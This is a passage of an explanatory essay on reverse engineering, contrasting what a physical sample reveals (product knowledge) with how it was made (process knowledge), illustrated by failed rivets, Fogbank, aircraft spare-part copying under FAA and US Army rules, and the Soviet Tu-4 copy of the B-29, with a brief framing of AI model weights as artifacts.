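# What a copied artifact reveals: product knowledge, process knowledge and AI model weights

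## What a sample shows and what it hides

Reverse engineering means working backwards from a finished artifact to a description that would let someone make or understand it. The artifact may be a valve, an aircraft, a chip or a vaccine. The motives are mostly ordinary. For example, a supplier goes out of business while its customers still need the part, or a manufacturer wants to compare a rival's product with its own. The old question of how much an artifact reveals about how it was made now also applies to AI models, because companies publish some of them as files that anyone may download.

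*The fundamentals of barriers to reverse engineering* (Curtis, Harston and Mattson, 2011) defines reverse engineering narrowly, as extracting information about a product from the product itself. It distinguishes this from imitation, which means replicating the product's performance. The distinction is useful because people can extract the information and still fail to replicate the performance, since the product doesn't contain everything its maker knows.

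Anyone who buys a loaf of sourdough can weigh it, measure the thickness of its crust, have a laboratory find its salt content and see how many days it takes to go stale. This is product knowledge, or knowledge of what the artifact is, meaning its geometry, composition, layout and behaviour. The baker also has process knowledge, which is knowledge of how to make the artifact reliably. She knows how wet the dough has to be with this month's flour, how long it should stand and at what temperature, when to fold it, and which loaves not to sell. Process knowledge covers materials, settings, sequence, tooling, inspection and the reasons for each. Some of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people hold through practice and have not, or cannot, put fully into documents. For example, the baker can tell that the dough is ready by pressing it with a finger, but she might have trouble writing down what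 she felt.

The word "reliably" matters a lot in that definition, because a keen amateur may well produce one loaf as good as the bakery's, but the bakery produces two hundred every morning.

### What a copier can measure, infer or never find

Facts about an artifact fall into three groups, according to what someone who holds only the artifact can do about them.

A copier can measure some facts directly, such as dimensions, weight, composition and electrical behaviour, though doing so can be expensive. Curtis and colleagues use an idea from the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel, who called information "sticky" in proportion to what it costs to move one more unit of it to where someone can use it. The diameter of a shaft is not sticky at all, because calipers can measure it. A free-form curved surface is stickier, because measuring it takes more expensive equipment and a practised operator.

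Even a part's shape can be copied inaccurately. Curtis and colleagues tried to reproduce some non-circular brass gears from a photocopier. They measured the gears with an optical comparator, which projects a magnified outline of a part, and entered the data by hand into a design program. They used a motion analysis to check that the teeth meshed, then cut acrylic prototypes at five times the size, and finally cut brass gears at true scale with a wire that erodes metal using electric sparks. The brass copies did not perform as well as the originals, which the team attributed to flaws in the data they had extracted. Nothing about the gears was secret, and the errors were all in properties that could be measured.

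The copier has to infer other facts from traces. A dark crust suggests a hot oven, and large, uneven holes in the crumb suggest a wet dough and a long rise. In metal, the traces include hardness, the pattern of crystal grains under a microscope and the scratches left by a cutting tool. To interpret these traces, the copier has to know which causes produce which effects, and often several causes remain possible. The dark crust, for example, could also come from a longer bake or from sugar in the dough.

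The remaining facts leave no trace in the loaf. Someone examining it cannot tell whether the salt went in before or after the flour, how many loaves the baker threw away, what she checks before a loaf goes on the shelf, or why she switched from another flour to this one.

Which group a fact falls into depends partly on the copier's equipment and skill. A better microscope can measure what previously had to be inferred, and an experienced metallurgist reads traces that a novice overlooks. Curtis and colleagues express this as a proportion, in which the total barrier to reverse engineering rises with the product's technical complexity and falls as the copier's resources and skill increase. This rule of thumb seems right for measured and inferred facts. It works less well for facts that left no trace in the sample, because more money and skill can only help the copier rediscover them by experiment.

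A copier with only one unit has a single value for each dimension and can't tell how far that dimension may vary before the maker rejects the part. Measuring many units lets the copier at least estimate the range.

### Why some facts leave no trace

A product may not reveal how it was made, mainly because several processes can yield the same product. Let *f*(*p*) be the product of process *p*, and suppose a copier has a product *x*. Studying *x* alone can show at most that the maker used one of the processes for which *f*(*p*) = *x*. This identifies the process if there is only one. If there are fifty, the copier can't tell which one the maker used, because all fifty would have produced exactly the same object.

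Manufacturing produces large sets of this kind, partly because later steps erase the marks of earlier ones. Grinding removes saw marks, and annealing (heating a metal and letting it cool slowly) removes the hardness the metal gained from cold rolling. Two products are "the same" only as far as the instruments can resolve, so a finer instrument may split some sets that looked indivisible, but it won't split all of them.

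If fifty processes give the same product, a copier can use any of them and doesn't need the original, which is why copying succeeds as often as it does. But the copier still has to find one of the fifty among thousands of processes that give a slightly different product, a search the original maker has already done. The copier also can't tell in advance which small differences are harmless, and may discover a harmful one only when the part is in service.

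The second reason is selection. A finished unit has passed the maker's tests and inspections, and the units that failed have been scrapped. Suppose two factories make the same bolt and spend one dollar on every bolt they start, but one accepts 99 in every 100 and the other accepts 60. A customer could not tell their accepted bolts apart, yet a good bolt costs the first factory about $1.01 and the second about $1.67 (the cost of starting a bolt divided by the share that passes). That difference may decide whether the product is worth making, but nobody could learn it from a single bolt. Somebody who bought several thousand might notice that the measured diameters stop abruptly at a certain value, as they would if an inspector rejected everything beyond it. This would be evidence of sorting, but it would not show how many bolts the factory threw away.

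### Rivets that were too soft

Processes sometimes leave marks that investigators can read. *Forensic Reverse Engineering*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, retells a case from a book that Colin Gagg, a forensic engineer at the Open University in England, wrote with two co-authors.

A dock worker noticed a split in the end panel of a loaded 33-foot freight container as it came off a ship. Workers at other ports soon found the same damage in containers of the same type. All had come from one factory within two months, and all had been carrying heavy machinery, not bulk goods spread evenly along the floor. The riveted seam between two panels had opened from bottom to top in every container. A mechanical engineer found nothing wrong with the design or the construction.

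The investigators then examined the parts and how the factory had made them. They ruled out the aluminium sheets as the cause and turned to the rivets, which showed no internal fault, wear or corrosion under the microscope. They worked out that once a rivet near the end of the seam gave way, its load passed to its neighbours, which could then fail in turn. A hardness test showed that the rivets were well below the strength specified on the engineering drawing. The drawing also called for solution heat treatment, in which the maker heats the alloy until its hardening elements dissolve and then cools it quickly, so that the metal can gain strength afterwards. An engineer found that the factory had installed a batch of rivets without this treatment because one employee had left it out.

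The investigators could detect the omission because solution treatment changes the metal. But the low hardness did not by itself show that the step had been skipped, since a rivet can also be soft because it is made of the wrong alloy. And the investigators knew the hardness was low only because they had a drawing to compare it with. A copier who had only a container from the bad batch would have measured the same hardness, assumed it was intended and reproduced the fault.

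Curtis and colleagues cite a firm that copied a butterfly valve, a disc that turns inside a pipe to control the flow, for an aircraft engine. The firm matched the original alloy and dimensions accurately but missed the heat treatment. The valve failed in use and the aircraft crashed. A hardness test on the original valve would quite possibly have given evidence of the treatment, but the copiers assumed that alloy and shape were a full description, and nothing on the part showed them that something was missing.

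### Fogbank

In both of those cases, somebody knew which step mattered. But the original makers of Fogbank, a classified material known by that code name and used in some American nuclear warheads, had missed something about their own process.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, set out to make the material again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the cost overrun reached $69 million, including $23 million for developing a substitute.

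A 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, gave the cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their product was purer than the old one. The old impurity turned out to be essential, so NNSA had to revise the process to keep it.

In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. It blames the usual difficulties of restarting complex production, made worse by retirements. The denial and the Los Alamos account can both be true, because a recipe may survive intact and still omit something that nobody knew to write down.

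The impurity does not fit neatly into any one of the three groups. It is physically present, so a chemist could in principle measure it, but the measurement would not have shown that it mattered. Curtis and colleagues describe the general problem that a product holds a great deal of information, and the reverse engineer has to separate what affects performance from what is superfluous. An analysis of almost any real material lists small amounts of unintended substances without showing which one matters.

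Fogbank also suggests that better documents are not always enough. The staff of the 1980s could not have recorded the importance of the impurity, because they were not aware of it. Their process had worked by luck, and later improvements stopped it from working.

### Whether processes stay secret longer than products

If selling a product gives rivals the product but not the process used to make it, firms should find processes easier to keep secret. The law also makes products easier to study than processes. Curtis and colleagues note that a firm that has legitimately acquired a product may take it apart to learn its trade secrets. The firm has no comparable right to enter the factory where the product was made.

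Economists have surveyed firms on versions of this question, and the results are less clear-cut than the argument. In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technical information reached competitors. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. The detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. That is fast enough to cast doubt on the idea that factories keep everything secret. But the one-year figure covers products and processes together, so it doesn't show which stayed secret longer. Information can also leak by routes other than the artifact. Engineers who change employers take process knowledge with them, and so do suppliers who sell the same machine to two competitors.

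Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers across 130 lines of business to rate, from 1 to 7, how well various means protected the profits from an innovation, with separate ratings for processes and products. Secrecy scored 4.31 for processes and 3.57 for products, while patents as a way of preventing duplication scored 3.52 for processes and 4.33 for products. This pattern would be expected if selling a product discloses the product itself but little about the process used to make it, since firms would then rely more on secrecy for processes and on patents for products.

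The pattern did not hold up in a later survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 American industrial research laboratories for what share of their innovations each means of protection had been effective. Secrecy averaged about 51 per cent for both products and processes. Patents still averaged higher for products, at 35 per cent compared with 23 per cent for processes.

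So the advantage of processes in the earlier survey had vanished in the later one, and it is not obvious why. Comparing the two directly is risky because one question was about what is typical in an industry and the other was about the share of a laboratory's own innovations. The managers surveyed in 1994 may also have been counting secrecy before launch, which protects a product well until customers can examine it. Both surveys record managers' opinions of how well secrecy works, not how many months a secret lasts. The results suggest that secrecy never protected processes clearly worse than products and in one large survey protected them clearly better, but they don't directly support the stronger claim that processes stay secret for longer.

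### The terms for AI models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a long calculation with a fixed layout and a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values. A computer has the model predict what comes next in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final values, called the model weights, determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They fit in a file, and anyone who has that file and a description of the layout can run the model.

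The training recipe consists of the data, their mixture and order, the algorithms, the settings and the stages of training that produced those numbers. In the terms used for bread and rivets, the weights are the artifact and the recipe is a large part of the process knowledge. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its developer has published the recipe.

Training usually runs in stages. The first and most general stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. One way to adapt it to these uses is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

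## A metal spare part copied without its drawings

Aircraft often stay in service long after the firms that supplied their parts have moved on to other work. The US Air Force received its first B-1 bomber in 1984 and still flies the type, but many of the original suppliers now put their capacity into newer programmes, according to McKay's *Reverse Engineering Aerospace Components*. McKay manages heat treatment at Thomas Instrument, a company that copies such parts. The original makers usually keep their drawings, so anyone else making a replacement has to work from the part itself.

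The US Army (2006) has a handbook for this work, MIL-HDBK-115A, which grew out of a trial programme between 1985 and 1987. The Army wanted to save money, because a firm that alone has the data for a part can overcharge for it. For civil aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a firm other than the original maker may sell a replacement. Its *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023) contains instructions for FAA engineers, and its *Application For Parts Manufacturer Approval Via Tests And Computations Or Identicality* (2014) contains advice for applicants.

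### From the sample to a working copy

Suppose an engineer needs two hundred steel pivot pins for a landing-gear door. The pins are 20 mm thick, with a hard surface to resist wear and a thin plating to resist rust. Their maker has closed, and the engineer has six unused pins from a warehouse.

The engineer should first check that he has to copy the pin. The US Army permits reverse engineering only when every other attempt to get the data has failed, and expects it to save money only on parts that are expensive or bought in large numbers. Old manuals and the drawings of neighbouring parts may show him what the pin does and what load it carries. But the Army doesn't let the people doing the work visit the maker's plant or see its confidential data, and none of them may be a recent employee of the maker. These rules keep the copy legal, but they also cut the engineer off from the people who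 have the tacit knowledge.

Before removing a pin from a door, McKay photographs the assembly and records its clearances, because he can't measure them after taking it apart. He also uses the parts that touch the pin to work out which alternative materials, platings and heat treatments a copy could have.

Measuring the pin gives the engineer its size and shape, but he still has to guess which dimensions matter and whether an odd one is deliberate. The US Army advises against rounding measurements, for example recording a 17.87 mm diameter as 18 mm, unless the copier knows the dimensions of the assembly around the part. A bearing fit that differs from the catalogue may be a mistake or may serve some purpose. Some manufacturers cut non-standard screw threads so that nobody can substitute another firm's part. A hole with no apparent use may have been used to hold the part in place during machining,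 in which case the new drawing should mark it as optional.

Next, the engineer analyzes the pin's chemical composition. X-ray fluorescence, in which a metal struck by X-rays gives off radiation characteristic of its elements, can identify much of the composition without damaging the pin (Levi, 2005, *Reverse engineering*). But portable instruments can't measure carbon, which has a large effect on how hard a steel can become, so the engineer sends a sample to a laboratory. The Army suggests a one-inch cube, but the pin is thinner than that, so he gives up a whole pin. He learns the composition of that pin, but not the range the maker would have accepted for each element. The FAA notes that a firm with few samples may have to hold its alloy within limits so narrow that it has trouble buying the metal. If the analysis resembles a standard grade of steel, the engineer will probably assume that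 the maker ordered that grade.

A hardness test presses a small, hard point into the metal and measures the dent. Levi points out that the test measures only the surface. The engineer may suspect the pin is softer inside, but he generally has to cut it open to prove it. A bad cut can make the hardness readings misleading.

Under a microscope, the polished and etched cross-section shows the depth of the hard layer and the grain of the core. If the maker forged the pin, the grain may follow its shape. The engineer now has a good idea of the kinds of treatment the pin received, but he knows only part of their order and doesn't know the temperatures or times.

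The copier then tries to make a pin. McKay considers this stage and the testing after it harder than the analysis, because standard methods may not work on the part and may not have worked for the original maker either. The copier revises the process plan and the fixtures that hold the work, scraps some parts and tries again. When he succeeds, he knows that one process works in his own shop. He still needs qualification tests to find out whether the pins it produces will last in an aircraft.

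### Tolerances

A tolerance is the range a dimension must fall within for the part to be accepted. The engineer can estimate it from the spread of his samples, but the estimate is poor when he has only a few.

Suppose he measures *n* pins picked at random from everything the factory shipped, and then somebody hands him one more. The new pin is equally likely to occupy any place in the order of size among the *n* + 1 pins. The chance that it is the smallest is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that it is the largest is the same. Otherwise it falls within the range he has already seen. On average, then, the range of his samples covers this share of production:

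1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

One pin covers nothing, and three cover half.

An unlucky sample can do much worse than the average. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)*, a reference page for statistical software, gives a result due to the statistician Samuel Wilks, from which the risk follows. The probability that the range of *n* samples covers at least a share *p* of production is 1 − *np*^(*n*−1) + (*n* − 1)*p*^*n*, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *p* set at 95 per cent, the figures are:

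| Pins measured | Average share of production covered | Chance of covering at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 71% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 94% | 45% |
| 93 | 98% | 95% |

A copier needs to measure 93 pins to be 95 per cent confident that their range covers at least 95 per cent of production. The US Army asks for at least two samples where possible, and the FAA says an applicant usually needs at least three. The Soviet engineers who took apart a single B-29 bomber had only one sample of any part that occurred once in the aircraft.

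All of this assumes random samples, but six pins from one warehouse shelf may well have come from one production run. The Army warns that parts from the same lot may differ very little and may even share a defect. The FAA asks for samples from separate lots or, if the lots are unknown, from different sources at different times.

Even 93 random pins would show only what the factory made. Suppose the drawing allowed the diameter to vary by 0.02 mm either way, the factory's grinder kept it within 0.005 mm, and the door would have worked with a pin 0.05 mm out. The engineer's measurements would all fall within the 0.005 mm, and he couldn't work out the other two figures from them. He might then pay for more precision than the door needs.

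The opposite mistake is more dangerous. It can happen when the factory met its tolerance by scrapping the pins at both extremes. The FAA's *Sample Size Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis for Turbine Aircraft Engine*, a draft for engine parts, calls such tolerances "inspected in". A copier who measures only a few parts sees what looks like an ordinary bell curve and may extend it to sizes the inspectors rejected. The FAA therefore advises copiers to stay within the sizes they have observed.

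Its general rule for replacement parts is similar. The tolerances of a copy may not go beyond the smallest and largest dimensions measured on the samples unless the applicant justifies wider ones, for example with fit checks or functional tests. This is strict when there are few samples. For a single dimension, limits taken from three pins would on average exclude half of the genuine pins. If a pin had five dimensions that varied independently, only about one genuine pin in 32 would fall within the limits on all five.

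The US Army also has copiers derive tolerances from the part's function. They measure the mating parts, calculate how far each dimension can vary before the assembly stops fitting or working, and set the widest safe tolerance so that more factories can make the part cheaply. This seems the better method where the function is well understood. It produces a new tolerance, which may be wider or narrower than the original.

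### Heat treatment

To give a steel core its strength, a maker quenches it, cooling it quickly from a high temperature, and then tempers it, reheating it so that it loses some hardness and gains toughness, or resistance to cracking. A longer time in the furnace can make up for a lower temperature. Metallurgists estimate the exchange with the Hollomon-Jaffe relation:

*P* = *T*(20 + log *t*)

Here *T* is the tempering temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), *t* is the time in hours, and the logarithm is to base ten. The constant 20 is a common choice, though the best value varies between steels. For a given steel quenched in the same way, treatments with the same *P* produce about the same hardness.

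One hour at 600 °C gives *T* = 873 and log *t* = 0, so *P* is 873 × 20, or 17,460. For ten hours, log *t* is 1, and the same *P* requires a temperature of 17,460/21, which is 831 kelvin or about 558 °C. Three hours at about 580 °C also gives the same *P*. The engineer can measure the hardness of the core and, if he has a chart for that steel, read off *P*. He can't work out the temperature and time from *P* alone, because many pairs give the same value.

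He can't choose between the pairs on hardness alone, because the choice can also affect the pin's toughness. Some alloy steels become brittle, with little change in hardness, when they spend hours at certain temperatures below about 600 °C or cool slowly through them, because impurities such as phosphorus collect at the boundaries between the grains. Whether ten hours at 558 °C would do this to the pin depends on the steel and its impurities, so two pins with the same hardness could differ a good deal in toughness. A hardness test exposed the untreated rivets in the freight containers, but it would not detect this kind of brittleness.

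The engineer can solve this problem by measuring toughness separately. He can cut notched bars from one of his trial pins and from an original he can spare, break both with a swinging hammer and compare the energy each absorbs. If the results agree, he has a treatment that gives the right hardness and toughness, whether or not the maker used it. But he has to think of testing toughness himself, because the hardness reading gives him no reason to. McKay advises copiers to consider testing the part again whenever its heat treatment, plating or material starts to differ from the original's.

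### The order of operations

If the microscope shows a hard surface layer 0.8 mm deep, the maker may have hardened the pin to that depth without grinding it afterward. Or he may have hardened it to 1.0 mm and then ground away 0.2 mm to correct the slight distortion that hardening causes. An engineer who hardens his pins to 0.8 mm and then finds that they need grinding will end up with a layer of 0.6 mm. He can easily fix this by cutting open a trial pin, seeing that the layer is too thin and hardening the next one more deeply.

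Electroplating can cause a fault that is much harder to see. It can leave hydrogen in hard steel, and the hydrogen can make a part crack under a steady load days after it has passed inspection. Manufacturers commonly bake such parts soon after plating to drive the hydrogen out. If a chemist examines a sound pin years later and finds little hydrogen, the maker may have baked it or may have used a plating method that introduced very little. An experienced plater would bake the copies anyway because he knows about the danger from his trade, though nothing in the pin indicates it. Copiers routinely depend on such general knowledge, and it works as long as the original maker did nothing unusual.

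The US Army wants the final documents to include what it calls Level 3 drawings, from which another factory could make the part without further design work. These include details of unique processes and any critical manufacturing and assembly sequences. Where the part doesn't show a sequence, the copier has to work one out and test it, and the drawing then records the copier's process.

Even the maker's own drawing might not have been enough to reproduce the part. The FAA tells its engineers to watch for notes on original drawings that require parts to match samples the firm's engineering department has approved, or that require approval of the source from raw stock to finished part. In such cases the drawing left out some of the process knowledge, and the firm controlled it by choosing its suppliers and keeping a reference part.

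### The tests the original had to pass

The engineer can't learn the test regime from the six pins. The test regime is the set of inspections and trials that decide which units are accepted, along with their pass marks. The maker may have checked every pin for cracks, pulled one in every hundred until it broke, or relied on a supplier's certificate. If the original process often made bad pins and careful inspection caught them, a faithful copy of the process without the inspection would put bad pins into aircraft.

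When the available documents contain too little information about testing, the US Army recommends a worst-case analysis. The copier works out how the part could fail, asks specialists where such parts usually fail, and designs tests accordingly. The Army considers tests that push a part to its limit, through overload, fatigue (repeated loading), vibration or temperature, the most convincing evidence that a copy is equivalent to the original.

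Some evidence about the original part is public. The FAA expects applicants to look for reported defects, accidents and safety orders involving the part they are copying, and to show that their design doesn't reproduce an unsafe condition. These records may reveal weaknesses that samples, especially unused ones, would not show.

McKay points out that designers sometimes make one feature weak on purpose, so that it breaks before something more important does. If the pin was meant to shear when the door jams, a tougher copy could pass every strength test and still transfer the load to the landing gear. To set a pass mark, the engineer has to work out the pin's purpose from the rest of the aircraft.

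### How the FAA approves a copy

An applicant without a licence from the original maker can seek FAA approval for a part by showing that its design is identical to the original in every respect, including tolerances, processes and specifications. Or the applicant can show with tests and calculations that the part meets the safety rules for the aircraft.

The FAA doesn't accept reverse engineering by itself as proof that a part's design is identical to the original. Its engineers are instructed to return such applications and direct the firm to tests and calculations, because reverse engineering "will not normally produce an identical design" and the applicant probably can't show that the tolerances and processes match. In practice, a firm can prove that the designs are identical only if it has the original drawing and its production specifications.

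Applicants who take the testing route often run the copy and a new original side by side under realistic conditions. The test plan must set the number of units, the conditions and the criteria for success in advance. The requirements depend on how dangerous a failure would be. A part whose failure would hardly matter may need little or no testing, while a part with a limited service life typically needs fatigue tests and controls on material and manufacture to keep later batches as durable as those tested.

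Comparing two sets of parts is statistically awkward. The usual test starts by assuming that they are the same and looks for evidence of a difference. When there are few samples, it often misses differences that are real, so a firm that tests very little is more likely to get the result it wants. In its draft on engine parts, the FAA objects that finding no significant difference is not the same as showing equivalence. It proposes to start by assuming that the parts differ by more than an allowed amount *d*, and to make the applicant produce evidence against that. The number of parts needed from each set is:

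*N* = 2*s*²(*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)²/*d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual parts vary, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ depend on the acceptable risk of a wrong answer in each direction. In the FAA's example, *s* is 8, *d* is 5 and the two *Z* values are 1.28 and 1.64. *N* comes to 44, so the firm has to test 44 originals and 44 copies. Halving the allowed difference would raise this to 176 of each.

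The draft also offers the easier option of sampling ten originals from each of at least three lots for properties such as dimensions, composition and tensile strength. The FAA concedes that this doesn't rigorously demonstrate equivalence. A pass means only that there is no reason to abandon the assumption that the two averages are equal.

The parts makers' trade association, MARPA, complained in *FAA Issues Draft “Sample Size” Advisory Circular that Would Apply to PMA* (2025) that the FAA seemed to want statistics in every comparison. It had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that statistical analysis is usually the wrong tool when a firm can measure a feature directly. That is reasonable for a simple part with a well-understood job, but the copier still needs some way to learn the spread. Comments published by ARSA (2025), a repair-station association, raise a harder objection. Firms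 often develop alternatives because the originals are in short supply, and the same shortage could make it practically impossible to collect the samples.

The engineer with six pins has this problem. The draft would not apply to him, because his pin isn't an engine part, but he could not have met either of its sample sizes. He has to rely on what he knows about the pin's function, on conservative limits and on tests of his own copies, which he can make in any number. The FAA also expects the holder of an approval to monitor the part's performance, investigate problems and correct them for as long as the part is in service.

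## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

In the second half of 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and the aircraft. It later let the crews leave through Iran but kept the bombers. The United States had refused to supply B-29s under Lend-Lease, its programme of military aid to allies, and the Soviet air force had only about 32 usable four-engined bombers, all of them outdated and unreliable Pe-8s. The Soviet copy of the B-29, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. *An American in Moscow*, an article from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, calls this the greatest example of reverse engineering ever.

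The B-29 was much harder to copy than a pivot pin. Developing and producing the bomber had cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The crew sat in pressurised compartments and aimed the guns by remote control.

Much of what we know from inside the project comes from Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked beside the chief designer, Andrei Tupolev. His account first circulated in the Soviet underground press in the early 1970s. The historian Von Hardesty interviewed him in 1991 and drew on his writings for Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. An archive-based Russian history by Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, in *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (2011), gives a less favorable picture of how quickly the copy became usable.

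### Three bombers with three uses

Stalin ordered the copy in June 1945 and cancelled a long-range bomber that Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev chose one B-29, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, to take apart in a Moscow hangar. He kept a second on the ground as a reference. The third, *Ramp Tramp*, kept flying so that Soviet crews could learn to handle a B-29 and engineers could record its performance.

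Taking the bomber apart destroyed evidence of how its parts fitted together, but Tupolev's engineers could still look at a complete aircraft. They also had some spare parts from a fourth B-29, which had crashed after its crew bailed out.

The bureau had orders to dismantle the bomber by reversing the steps Boeing and its suppliers had followed to assemble it. Technicians measured, photographed, weighed and described each part and identified its material. Separate institutes studied the materials, the engines and propellers, the aerodynamics and strength, and the onboard equipment. The engineers often had only one example of a part, which was not enough to estimate its tolerances.

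In Smithsonian magazine, Hardesty writes that a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings covering about 105,000 parts. Other accounts say there were 105,000 drawings. Hardesty's version seems more likely, because identical parts can share a drawing. He also says that Tupolev coordinated 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other bodies. Засыпкин and colleagues put the number of factories and institutes at more than 500, possibly because they left out some smaller suppliers.

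### The order to copy everything

Stalin wanted an exact copy because he expected one change to force others. If a factory substitutes a slightly larger pump, for example, somebody has to redesign the bracket, and then the pipe that runs past it. Some suppliers lobbied to use their own products or methods, but Tupolev generally held them to the Boeing sample.

Exact copying also reduces how much the copier has to understand. An engineer who doesn't know why a duct bends at a certain point can bend his own duct there. If he straightens it, he has to find out whether the bend mattered. The staff who remade Fogbank had a similar problem when they unknowingly removed an impurity that the material needed.

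But a copier also reproduces things that don't matter. Tupolev's team copied the interior paint scheme and a repair patch on the fuselage, and a rumour later spread that they had even copied battle damage. Kerber told Hardesty that such stories were partly true but left out the motive. The team copied trivial details so that Lavrentiy Beria's secret police could not accuse them of ignoring Stalin's order. Tupolev had already spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans. He still departed from the original on less visible and more important parts when he had to.

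### An aluminium skin that Soviet mills could not roll

The B-29's standard skin was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick. Anyone with a micrometer could measure this, but Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and could not roll sheet to that thickness. Tupolev instead used sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, depending on the part of the aircraft.

Choosing the sheet was harder than rounding to the nearest size. Suppose an engineer can replace a 1.5875 mm panel with either 1.5 mm or 1.8 mm sheet of the same alloy. The panel's weight is proportional to its thickness, but the load at which a flat panel buckles under compression is proportional to the cube of its thickness:

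| Thickness | Weight compared with the original | Buckling load compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 6% lower | 16% lower |
| 1.5875 mm | the same | the same |
| 1.8 mm | 13% higher | 46% higher |

If the engineer always chooses the thicker sheet, the added weight shortens the bomber's range. To choose the thinner one, he has to know that the panel can safely lose 16 per cent of its resistance to buckling. The panel doesn't show how much load Boeing's designers expected it to carry, or how much margin they added.

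According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet engineers therefore had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before they chose a sheet for it. This meant redoing part of Boeing's design work. They did it well enough that the Tu-4 was only about 1 per cent heavier than the B-29, and its skin was stronger in some places.

The thickness was product knowledge, which the engineers could get by measuring the sample. But because the mills couldn't reproduce that thickness, the engineers also needed to know the reasons for it, which they couldn't learn from the sample. A copier with the right rolling mill could have built a sound wing without knowing those reasons.

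### An engine from a licensed family

Tupolev didn't ask for a copy of the B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350. The Soviet designer Arkadiy Shvetsov supplied his own ASh-73TK, which produced 2,300 horsepower compared with the Wright's 2,200. His design was not wholly independent, since Soviet factories had been making another Wright engine under licence since the late 1930s and the ASh-73TK had similar cylinders, according to Ingenium. The government did order a copy of the B-29's turbochargers, which use exhaust gas to drive a compressor that gives the engine enough air at high altitude.

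For the engine, the Soviets relied heavily on their years of experience building a related design. Unlike a captured engine, a manufacturing licence usually comes with drawings and instructions, and often with help from the original maker.

Even so, the first Tu-4's engines had a service life of only 25 hours, which might have been enough for two or three flights at full range. The engineers spent much of the following year raising it to 200 hours. Early aircraft also suffered from overheating and propeller failures, and some engines caught fire.

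CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on Hardesty's research, says that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws and mentions the American bomber's engine fires. But the Soviet engine was not a copy of the American one, so engine fires in both bombers are weak evidence of a copied flaw. Both teams were trying to get a lot of power from a large air-cooled engine and may have run into the same problem separately. The copied turbochargers may also have contributed.

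### Guns, electronics and tyres

The fire-control system seemed likely to be the hardest part to copy. Gunners sat behind transparent domes and aimed guns in turrets elsewhere on the aircraft, with help from analogue computers made by General Electric. A gunner could take control of any turret he was in a position to aim. The designer I. I. Toropov reproduced the system, which amazed Tupolev and alarmed Western observers who had thought Soviet industry incapable of it.

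The size of the computers' components probably helped Toropov, because an engineer could remove each one, test it and trace its connection to the next. His success also involved more than tracing, because the Soviets replaced the American machine guns with 23 mm cannon. A cannon shell follows a different path from a machine-gun bullet, so someone presumably had to understand how the computer corrected the aim to change the correction.

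Other equipment caused longer delays. Засыпкин and colleagues report that the B-29's instruments and electronics took 20 times as much labour to make as the Pe-8's. They name onboard equipment as the main reason the programme fell behind.

The Soviets had planned to order radar sets, propellers, wheels, bearings and spark plugs for their copy from the United States, along with 60 kinds of instrument, 300 tonnes of rubber and 35 tonnes of stainless steel. But relations with the United States were getting worse, the Americans set conditions that the Soviets couldn't meet, and the purchase fell through.

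This shopping list is good evidence of the gap between having a sample and being able to make it. The Soviets could cut open as many spark plugs from the B-29's engines as they liked. A plug's shape is easy to measure, but its insulator has to survive repeated heating, its electrode must not burn away, and a factory has to produce thousands of plugs with very few defects. The planners evidently thought buying plugs would be quicker than learning how to make them.

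Accounts disagree about where the tyres came from. Smithsonian magazine says that Soviet industry couldn't make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. Ingenium mentions an attempt in 1946 to buy wheels, tyres and brakes, which astonished some Western experts who had dismissed reports of a copy. But Засыпкин and colleagues say that after the American purchase failed, the Soviets had to make everything at home. Smithsonian and Засыпкин could both be right if surplus tyres went on the early aircraft and Soviet ones on the rest. The surplus market was unlikely to provide enough replacement tyres for a large fleet for years.

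### Knowledge that was not in the aircraft

State Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan had to set up a production line from the drawings. It sent 106 people to Moscow to work on drawings and production methods while Tupolev's bureau was still studying the bomber. At the peak, 675 engineers were working on processes and tooling. The plant created three new workshops, including one for full-size templates, and re-equipped 13 others. It moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 new ones, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills.

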